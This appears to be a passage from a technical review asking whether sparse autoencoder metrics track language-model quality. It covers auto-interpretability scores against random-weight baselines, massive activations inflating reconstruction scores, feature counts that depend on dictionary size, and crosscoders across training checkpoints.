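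Similarly, Heap and colleagues found that random versions of Pythia-70M, one of their smaller models, had relatively low auto-interpretability scores, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed in larger models. If the scores were a good diagnostic of model quality, the gap would widen with size, because larger trained models have learned more that a random network lacks.

The difference between trained and random models was clearer for board games than for language. Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In language, Heap and colleagues argue, a rare word such as "serendipitous" is also a rare concept, so an SAE that looks for sparse patterns will often find something meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at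 once, needn't be rare in the same way. The random-weight result may therefore depend on how closely the sparse patterns in the data match the concepts that people recognise.

Some early readers compared the result to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Another thought single-token features explained the similar scores, since "fires on this word" is the easiest description to write and to check. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and don't claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. Their paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title emphasises the metrics. These arguments are a reasonable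 defence of SAEs, but they don't support using the scores to judge a model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the null test on GPT-2 with a different measure. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer, changing only the random seed, and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. A feature counted as reappearing if the other SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In the trained model, 52% of features were stable. In a random GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, although its features could still get high detection scores.

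The descriptions suggest that stability is related to what a feature responds to. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction damaged next-token predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Stability therefore passes a null test that detection fails, but it would be hard to use for comparing trained models. Measuring it requires several SAEs for each model, and the result depends heavily on their design. On the same layer of the same GPT-2 model, the stable share was 81% for one standard SAE and 50% for a TopK SAE that allowed 80 active features. The share also varied by layer, and the pattern across layers differed between model families.

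Another possible measure is a feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which tests whether a description predicts how the model's text changes when researchers boost the feature. Trained SAEs had clearly different scores from random SAEs on the same model. A random transformer would probably fail this test too, because it writes gibberish with or without the intervention, but reading its output would show that without the test.

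### Comparing trained models

Passing the null test doesn't make scores comparable between models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small sets of a transformer's own dimensions, without an SAE, and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Trained score | Random-weight score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 |
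| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 |

Training raised the score in all three models, which is evidence that at least some feature scores can detect learning. However, Mistral's lead over Qwen was larger with random weights than with trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* attributes Mistral's high random score to its smaller vocabulary. Mistral has the highest trained score, but Qwen gained the most from training. Anyone comparing models by this score would therefore need a random-weight baseline for each one. This test used only one random seed per model.

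The auto-interpretability scores themselves are also noisy. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. They treat values below 0.5 as poor:

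| What changed | Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | Fuzzing, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of passages | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model writing the description | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including a simple rewording of the description. Scores can legitimately vary between sources of text, since a feature for computer code may have little to respond to on Wikipedia. But they were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text.

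Averages were much steadier than the scores of single features. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. Heap and colleagues' comparison relies mainly on averages over 100 features, so the noise in single-feature scores doesn't invalidate it. The noise matters more for their finding that some trained features combine high entropy with a high fuzzing score, because that finding depends on individual features' scores.

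Even a perfectly reliable score could reflect a model's design more than its quality. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that only a few of its neurons are active at once. Its neurons were far easier to describe than those of an ordinary transformer with the same validation loss, which predicted text equally well. When a language model described 100 of the sparse model's neurons and used the descriptions to classify new passages, its average accuracy was 0.866. The score was 0.605 for the ordinary transformer with the same loss and 0.667 for one with the same width as the sparse model. The test used neurons rather than SAE features, but the scoring method is much the same.

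## Reconstruction error when one direction holds most of the variance

FVU, unlike an auto-interpretability score, doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, so anyone with the same SAE and activations will compute the same value. Comparing that value between models is still risky, because in many transformers a few enormous values account for nearly all the variance in the activations. An SAE can reproduce those values almost perfectly and do badly on everything else. Model quality here means next-token loss or, for vision models, performance on later tasks.

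### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave these numbers their name in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four were massive. The largest was around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. Massive activations always occurred in the same two entries of the activation vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and shrank in the last few layers.

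The values of these few numbers hardly depend on the text. Replacing them with their averages left LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. The model uses them as constants. They direct the model's attention to the tokens that carry them, which adds roughly the same vector to the attention output for every other token.

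However, a model can be good without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with explicit constants in its attention layers. It had no massive activations and performed as well as the standard version. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also suppressed massive activations without making language modelling worse. A measurement that depends on the size of these activations can therefore differ between two equally good models.

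Massive activations also grow with training time and model size. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues tracked them through the training of nine Pythia models in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). These activations were absent at the start, and in the middle layers they usually kept growing throughout training. By the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion one and 3,200 times in the 12-billion one.

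### From reported error to content error

Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few huge values can dominate it. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 3,000 along some direction and the other 99 have a value of 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or 89,100. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 900, this direction holds 99% of the total.

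The direction along which a set of vectors varies most is its first principal component, or PC1. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1's share of the variance, w, ranged from about 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten language models. They then trained TopK SAEs on these layers, with four times as many features as the activation vector has entries and 64 features active per token.

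By Pythagoras's theorem, an SAE's squared error is its squared error along PC1 plus its squared error in all the directions at right angles to PC1. The variance splits in the same way, with a share w along PC1 and 1 − w elsewhere. If content FVU is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1, then

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (content FVU)

This is true of any SAE. What Delisle and Tan found by experiment is that SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so we can drop the first term:

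content FVU ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w)

The measured values agreed with this approximation to within 0.2%.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 99.888%, so 1 − w was 0.00112. The SAEs' reported FVU was 0.00037, meaning they explained 99.96% of the variance. But dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so they left a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The reported FVU understated this error by a factor of about 890.

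Delisle and Tan give these figures for nine models, listed here from the highest next-token loss to the lowest:

| Model | Model's loss | PC1's share | Reported FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 |
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
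| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |

Qwen has the lowest reported error of the nine and the highest content error. Gemma-2-9B has the highest reported error, but its content error is exactly in the middle.

The same problem affects comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose that PC1's share of the variance grows from 80% to 96% during training while content FVU stays at 0.25. Reported FVU would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, which would look like progress even though the SAE had become no better at reconstructing the variance outside PC1.

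The length of the test passages also affects FVU. When Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia-160M, FVU was 0.024 on passages of 128 tokens and 0.119 on passages of 2,049 tokens. Massive activations tend to occur near the start of a passage, so longer passages dilute them, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%. Content FVU barely changed, from 0.194 to 0.178.

### Moving the large activations out of the way

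Delisle and Tan showed the effect in a vision model without changing its trained weights. The model, DINOv2, learned from unlabelled images. It divides a picture into patches and computes an activation for each, and a few patches get massive activations. Researchers can move these to a register, an extra token that doesn't represent any part of the picture, by redirecting the output of the neurons that produce them. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on patch activations from one layer of the original network, two altered versions, and a separate DINOv2 model that had registers throughout its training.

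| Version | PC1's share | Reported FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Two neurons redirected | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Fifty neurons redirected | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Redirecting fifty neurons made the reported FVU 32 times as high but raised content FVU by only 25%. Most of the increase in reported FVU came from removing the one direction that the SAE could reconstruct easily, so someone who saw only the reported figures might wrongly conclude that the network's activations had become far harder to describe. Redirecting two neurons raised the reported FVU more than sixfold and content FVU by less than 2%.

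According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, DINOv2 models with registers do better on downstream tasks than those without. But the reported FVU is 33 times as high for the model with registers, so ranking the two models by reconstruction error would put them in the wrong order. The gap is much smaller with content FVU, but the model with registers still has the higher error.

The experiment used only 512 training and 128 test images. Content FVU also excludes something different in each row, because PC1 is an ordinary direction with 4% of the variance once the massive activations are gone. The 25% increase is therefore only a rough estimate of how much harder the rest became to reconstruct.

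### Important features that don't recur

Massive activations also distort rankings of features by importance. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by deleting it from the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much the model's loss rose. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained with a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. We would expect the opposite, since more important features should appear more consistently across SAEs.

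This happens because an SAE can represent PC1 in many ways. If an activation has a value of 1,000 along PC1, one feature pointing along PC1 can represent it exactly. Two features that point 60° to either side of PC1, each with an activation of 1,000, can too, because their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so its training doesn't favor the single feature. There are infinitely many such pairs, and each training run learns a different set of features.

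Deleting one feature of the pair leaves 500 along PC1 and an error of about 866 in a direction unrelated to the text. The model's loss then rises sharply, which makes the feature look important. Delisle and Tan tested this by deleting only the part of each top-50 feature that is perpendicular to PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the rise in loss.

Stable, important features aren't necessarily a sign of a well-organised model. Across models, the share of top-50 features that recurred mostly reflected PC1's dominance, and was lower where PC1 was more dominant (correlation −0.93). The share was 87% in Gemma-2-2B and 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

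To correct this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The share of top-50 features that recurred then rose to 99.5% in Qwen and 93.5% in Gemma-2-2B, so the large gap between the two models disappeared. In GPT-2 it rose from 5.5% to 73%. For SAEs that are already trained, leaving features that point partly along PC1 out of the ranking worked about as well. SAEs with the older penalty on the size of feature activations hardly had the problem even without a correction.

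Training without PC1 also lowered content FVU, by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the standard SAEs for three of the models were partly aligned with PC1. The correction doesn't make SAEs stable in general, though, since only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred.

### The same loss increase in a weak and a strong model

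Loss recovered measures damage to the model's predictions, so it doesn't depend on how variance is distributed. But it uses a lenient baseline, in which the layer's output is set to zero. This also removes the massive activations, and LLaMA2-7B broke down when researchers removed only those. Part of a high score may therefore come from restoring a few constant values.

Comparing models adds another difficulty. Loss falls roughly as a power of training compute, towards a floor set by the unpredictability of text. The closer a model is to the floor, the more compute it takes to lower the loss by a given amount. As a hypothetical example, suppose the floor is 1.5 and

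loss = 1.5 + c × compute^(−0.1)

where c is a constant. An SAE then adds 0.2 to the loss of a weak model and of a strong one:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Loss with SAE | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Loss with zeros | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Loss recovered | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Compute that would give the loss with SAE | 39% of original | 3.5% of original |

The strong model scores slightly higher, although inserting the SAE cancels the benefit of more than 96% of its training compute, compared with 61% for the weak model. This is why Gao and colleagues prefer to convert the loss into equivalent compute. That conversion requires a scaling curve for the model family, which outsiders often don't have.

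The older score, loss recovered against the zero baseline, is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports it alongside the plain increase in loss. The plain increase is easier to interpret but isn't a clear sign of model quality either. With Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs for Pythia, it fell from 0.18 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.16 for 160 million and 0.11 for 1.4 billion, then rose to 0.24 for 6.9 billion.

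A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), recommends reporting reconstruction and downstream loss separately. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a small research log from February 2026, illustrates why. With eight active features, SAEs explained 81% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-70M and 96% in Pythia-410M. But inserting the SAEs raised loss by 66% in Pythia-70M and 77% in Pythia-410M, a difference within the noise. The squared error per token was almost four times as large in Pythia-410M, but the total variance was 18 times as large, so the unexplained fraction was smaller. Each result comes from a single SAE.

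### What the remaining error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of SAE error can be predicted from the original activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. They studied published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. This also excluded the opening tokens, where massive activations are most common.

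A linear function of the activation predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Linear functions explained more of the variance in the error's size, 70–95%. Tokens that were hard for small SAEs to reconstruct were usually hard for large ones too.

The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, so some of it probably consists of features that a larger SAE would find. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given L0. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, it was about 12% of the activation variance. A curve fitted to the total error levelled off at about 19% as the dictionary grew. SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on the nonlinear part had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear part. Both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

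Gao and colleagues also found a floor for GPT-4, which their fitted formula puts at about 20% of the variance for SAEs with 32 active features. They suggest that activations may contain noise or some structure that SAEs can't capture. Even content FVU therefore combines error from having too few dictionary entries with error that nobody fully understands or has so far linked to how capable a model is.

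### Does the corrected error track capability?

No study seems to have set out to answer this, but the figures for the nine models allow a rough check. Reported FVU is barely correlated with the models' loss (Spearman 0.18). For content FVU the correlation is −0.88, so the models that predicted text best tended to have the worst reconstructions. With SAEs trained without PC1, it is −0.73.

That correlation is strong, but in the opposite direction from what you would expect if low error were a sign of quality. A simple explanation is that Delisle and Tan allowed 64 active features for every model, although the activation vectors have 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. With the corrected SAEs, content FVU correlates about as strongly with model size (0.70) as with loss. The models also split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable.

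Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries, which suggests the same thing. Massive activations are an unlikely cause there, because the researchers first scaled every activation to the same length. For their GPT-2 SAEs, prepared the same way, content FVU was only 1.03 times the reported FVU, compared with 10.9 times when Delisle and Tan measured the same SAEs' error in the original units. But the GPT-4 comparison varied model size without separating it from capability.

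The amount of SAE training can also change how the models rank. In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, SAEs with 32 active features raised the loss of Pythia-70M by 27% and of Pythia-410M by 29%. After ten times as much SAE training, the increases were 10% and 8%. A fairer test would train every SAE until its error stopped falling, then compare content FVU across models of the same size and design, such as those Kulkarni and colleagues trained with different settings.

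## Counting features across models and checkpoints

A more capable model presumably represents more concepts, so an SAE might find more features in it, but only up to the number of entries in the SAE's dictionary, which researchers choose. Model quality here means loss or benchmark accuracy, although the most direct evidence compares feature counts with parameter counts.

### More features in larger models

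In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) counted features in four models from the Qwen and Llama families. For each token, they used gradients to find the layer that mattered most for the model's next prediction. They then trained a single TopK SAE on the activations from these layers. The count rose from 433 features in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many for 16 times the parameters. They conclude that larger models contain more structure for an SAE to find.

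| Model | Entries in activation vector | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Features counted | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The dictionary always had eight times as many entries as the activation vector had dimensions, so larger models had larger dictionaries. The feature count for Llama-3.1-8B is almost twice the size of the whole dictionary for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the smaller model could not have matched it, whatever it had learned.

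The 32-fold increase is also between models from different families. Within the Llama family, the count rose 2.6-fold as the number of parameters rose about 8-fold and the dictionary doubled in size. Within the Qwen family, the count rose 31-fold as the number of parameters rose about 14-fold and the dictionary quadrupled in size. Dictionary size can't explain all of the Qwen increase, because the share of the dictionary included in the count also rose, from 6% to 46%.

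The counting rule may explain some of the rest. Zeng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts across 10 million tokens of text. This measures how strongly a feature fires, not whether anyone can understand it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 99.9% of the features fired at least once, but only 6% counted as interpretable. Zeng and colleagues also had a language model rate how coherent features were, but only for samples of 100.

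A threshold of 15 is also harder to reach in a small model. The researchers rescaled each activation vector so that its entries had a standard deviation of 1, which makes the vector's length the square root of its number of entries. That is about 30 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. A feature therefore had to reach half the vector's length to be counted in the smaller model, but less than a quarter in the larger one. The effect may be smaller than this, because the larger model's vector was split among four times as many active features. A recount with a threshold scaled to each model would show how much it matters.

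The count also depends on the method. On Llama-3.2-1B, with the same dictionary size, an ordinary TopK SAE trained on one layer found 2,916 features that met the rule, while the new method found 5,319. Changing the method multiplied the count by 1.8, compared with 2.6 for moving from the 1-billion to the 8-billion Llama model.

Model size would confound even a perfectly fair count across these four models. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether the count predicts which of two models of the same size is better.

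### Larger dictionaries on one model

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the size of the dictionary. The model was an image generator that can produce many different pictures from the same prompt. For pairs of pictures of a monster, they computed the gradient for changing the embedding of the word "monster" to make one picture more like the other. They then trained TopK SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients, with 32 features active per gradient, and counted the features that were active for at least one gradient.

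| Dictionary size | Active features | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

The count rose sixfold even though the model and the data stayed the same. It grew by 41–49% each time the dictionary doubled and showed no sign of levelling off. If language-model activations behaved the same way, the difference in dictionary size between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B would by itself roughly double the count. This is only a rough guide, because the count came from gradients for one word in an image generator, which are very different from language-model activations.

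The count also depended on the input. In a separate set of SAEs with 2,048 features each, Skierś and colleagues found 1,425 active features for monsters and 1,880 for cars. The concepts ranked differently under principal component analysis. Of the five concepts, people had the second-most SAE features but the second-fewest significant principal components.

### Splitting, curved features and dead features

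One reason for the growth is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. The model had not changed, and the larger dictionary only described the same activations in finer detail.

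Splitting can go much further when a model represents something as a curve or surface. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. Each feature covered a short arc, and adding features kept lowering the training loss until there were dozens. Counting the SAE's features would therefore count this one circle dozens of times.

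They also worked out what this could do to a large dictionary. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n dictionary entries leaves an error proportional to n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features that a dictionary with N entries finds is proportional to

N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large represents only 5.4 times as many distinct features. The other new entries describe common curved features in finer detail. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented 3 million distinct features.

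Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When their artificial features also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped dividing them into more arcs. If real activations are more like those features, curved features inflate the count of dictionary entries only slightly. But without knowing the features' shapes, we can't use that count to work out how many things the model represents.

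Dead features, which never fire on the test text, have the opposite effect. Their number depends heavily on the design of the SAE. Zeng and colleagues compared several designs on Llama-3.2-1B, all with 16,384 features. In their own SAE, 99.8% of features fired at least once, compared with 29.0% in an SAE with the older penalty on feature activations and 8.8% in a design that covered several layers at once. The number of live features in the same model therefore ranged from about 1,400 to over 16,000. The count also depends on the amount of test text. A feature that fires about once in a million tokens would look alive on their 10 million test tokens but probably dead on 100,000.

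### Stable counts and unstable features

The count can be very steady when the tool is held fixed. Across three random seeds, the count for Llama-3.2-1B averaged 5,319, with a standard deviation of 46. Training the SAE on three times as much text raised the count to 5,579, and using a different collection of web text gave 5,300.

The count can stay steady even when the SAEs find different features. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, only about half the features recurred reliably when the seed changed. Delisle and Tan found that the features ranked most important could be the least likely to recur.

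The amount of training data affects the features as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A feature counted as strictly matched if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. On Gemma-2-2B, the results for two designs were as follows (BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens):

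| Training tokens | Same partner, ReLU | Strictly matched, ReLU | Same partner, BatchTopK | Strictly matched, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction scores showed little of these differences. One ReLU SAE had a loss recovered of 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. Partners with low similarity could respond to quite different things. For example, a feature for the word "average" in the smaller run had a partner that fired on mathematical formatting.

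These percentages may be higher than they would be for SAEs that differ in both seed and data. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the two SAEs started from the same random values.

### A shared dictionary for several checkpoints

Following one training run removes model size and architecture as confounds, but training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes features hard to track. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) explains that each SAE numbers its features in its own way, so feature 500 at one checkpoint has no particular connection to feature 500 at the next. Matching features afterwards is unreliable, the paper adds, because even a change of seed produces a partly different dictionary. A feature that seems to disappear may be one that the second SAE happened not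 to learn.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the activations for the same token at three checkpoints. The crosscoder combines them into one list of features h, then rebuilds each activation from that list:

h = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂ᵢ = Dᵢh + cᵢ, for i = 1, 2 and 3

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eᵢ and decoder matrix Dᵢ, but all checkpoints share the same features. A feature's direction can therefore change over training while its index stays the same. If its column in D₁ is close to zero and its column in D₃ is large, the feature emerged between the first checkpoint and the last.

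In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". For each feature, they estimated how much deleting it would weaken the model's preference for the right verb at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the total across checkpoints. In Pythia, one feature that detects prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, so nearly all its effect came at the last checkpoint.

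This measure tracks a feature's effect on the task more closely than the size of the decoder columns does. When the researchers deleted the most important features one at a time, the relative damage at two checkpoints had an average Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with their measure, compared with 0.79 for decoder size in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. A feature can be present at a checkpoint without contributing much to the task, so a count of the features present could rise without any effect on accuracy.

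Changes in the features only partly matched changes in task accuracy. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, while features for particular strings, such as "-ans", gave way to features for broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. Accuracy then stayed level until 286 billion tokens. Most of the important features at 4 billion tokens still mattered at 286 billion, but many others mattered at only one of the two checkpoints. In BLOOM, accuracy was similar at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but different languages relied on more of the same features at the later checkpoint.

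The later changes may reflect real progress, since a model's general loss keeps falling long after it has mastered verb agreement. Bayazit and colleagues didn't compare the features with that loss. They also chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and shifts in the activations, so the early match between features and accuracy isn't an independent test. The crosscoder also didn't fit every checkpoint equally well. Inserting its reconstructions raised Pythia's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the small early increases to the high loss those checkpoints already had, but the crosscoder may also have missed more of what the finished model represents.

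### When features rise and fall

He et al. extended the method to 32 checkpoints by applying it to weights instead of activations. They fitted one dictionary to the unembedding matrix, which has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The dictionary reconstructs each token's row at every checkpoint from a small share of its features, and it explained 81–92% of the variance in Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and in OLMo-2-7B. This approach doesn't require running text through the model, but it describes only how the model turns its final activations into words.

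The researchers sorted features by how their strength changed over training. In the two smaller Pythia models, some features peaked early and faded, some persisted and others emerged late. Nearly all the features in Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. These shares changed with dictionary size and sparsity, and could depend on a few checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and faded, but that share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

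The timing of change was much more robust. He and colleagues combined six measures of how the features changed between neighbouring checkpoints. In all three Pythia models, the combined score peaked between about steps 512 and 1,600, roughly 1% of the way through training. Of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave the same window. Tests on the rows, without any dictionary, support the result. In Pythia-160M, simple classifiers could identify all 35 word categories tested, such as animal nouns, by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B had a similar early peak, but it wasn't clearly above chance.

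However, an earlier feature peak can accompany better early performance without predicting a better final model. The researchers trained 31-million-parameter models with different learning rates for the unembedding matrix. The typical feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. After 270 million tokens, the model with the highest rate had a loss 1.20 lower than the model with the normal rate. By the end of training, at 10 billion tokens, all the losses were within 0.06 of one another. Each setting had only one run.

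In the same work, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512. The model's verb choice was still at chance at that point because the unembedding matrix did not yet use that information. A feature that appears before accuracy improves may therefore be real early progress, but how soon it affects accuracy depends partly on training settings.

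### L0 as a setting and as a result

L0 may not be a better measure, even though it doesn't count rare features one by one, because researchers also choose it in SAEs other than TopK ones. Ghosh and colleagues set it to 80 or 160 in their BatchTopK SAEs and used the same numbers as targets for another design. Zeng and colleagues also chose the fourfold difference in L0 between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

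When SAE training penalizes feature activations, L0 is a result of training, but it still depends on the size of the penalty. On Gemma-2-2B, raising the penalty from 0.012 to 0.015 lowered L0 from 1,290 to 914. L0 also depended on the amount of SAE training data, and with a penalty of 0.012 it was 1,400 after 5 million tokens, rather than 1,290.

Bayazit and colleagues kept the penalty, dictionary size and amount of training data the same for all their crosscoders. L0 varied widely, but not in a consistent direction. For pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, it was:

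| Model | Earliest pair | Middle pair | Latest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 88 | 214 | 190 |
| OLMo-1B | 184 | 227 | 182 |
| BLOOM-1B | 211 | 112 | 96 |

All three models got better at verb agreement, but L0 fell throughout in BLOOM and rose before falling in the other two. Each L0 value describes a pair of checkpoints, so it can't be assigned to just one.

The scale of the activations can also affect L0. If every activation doubles, the squared reconstruction error becomes four times as large, but the penalty only doubles. This makes it worthwhile to use more features, so L0 tends to rise even though the activations contain the same information. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling the activations before training the SAE.

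### What a fair count would hold fixed

A fair comparison would train the SAEs with the same design, text and number of tokens for every model, on a layer at the same relative depth. It would rescale the activations in the same way, count features on the same text, and set any threshold relative to the length of the activation vector. It would also train each SAE long enough that more data no longer changed the result.

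Dictionary size is harder to choose. Using the same size for every model gives larger models fewer entries per activation dimension, but scaling the size with that dimension gives them larger dictionaries and so a higher possible feature count. The simplest solution is to compare models whose activation vectors have the same length, and to check whether their ranking by feature count stays the same across several dictionary sizes. L0, the average number of features active per input, also needs to be controlled. Researchers could compare feature counts at several fixed L0 values, or fix the reconstruction error and measure how many active features each model needs to reach it.

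Running the tool with several seeds on each model would show which features recur, and grouping features with similar directions would reduce the effect of feature splitting. Running it on a random-weight version of each model would show how much of the count comes from the text and the tool. The remaining differences in count would need to predict held-out loss or benchmark scores among models of the same size.

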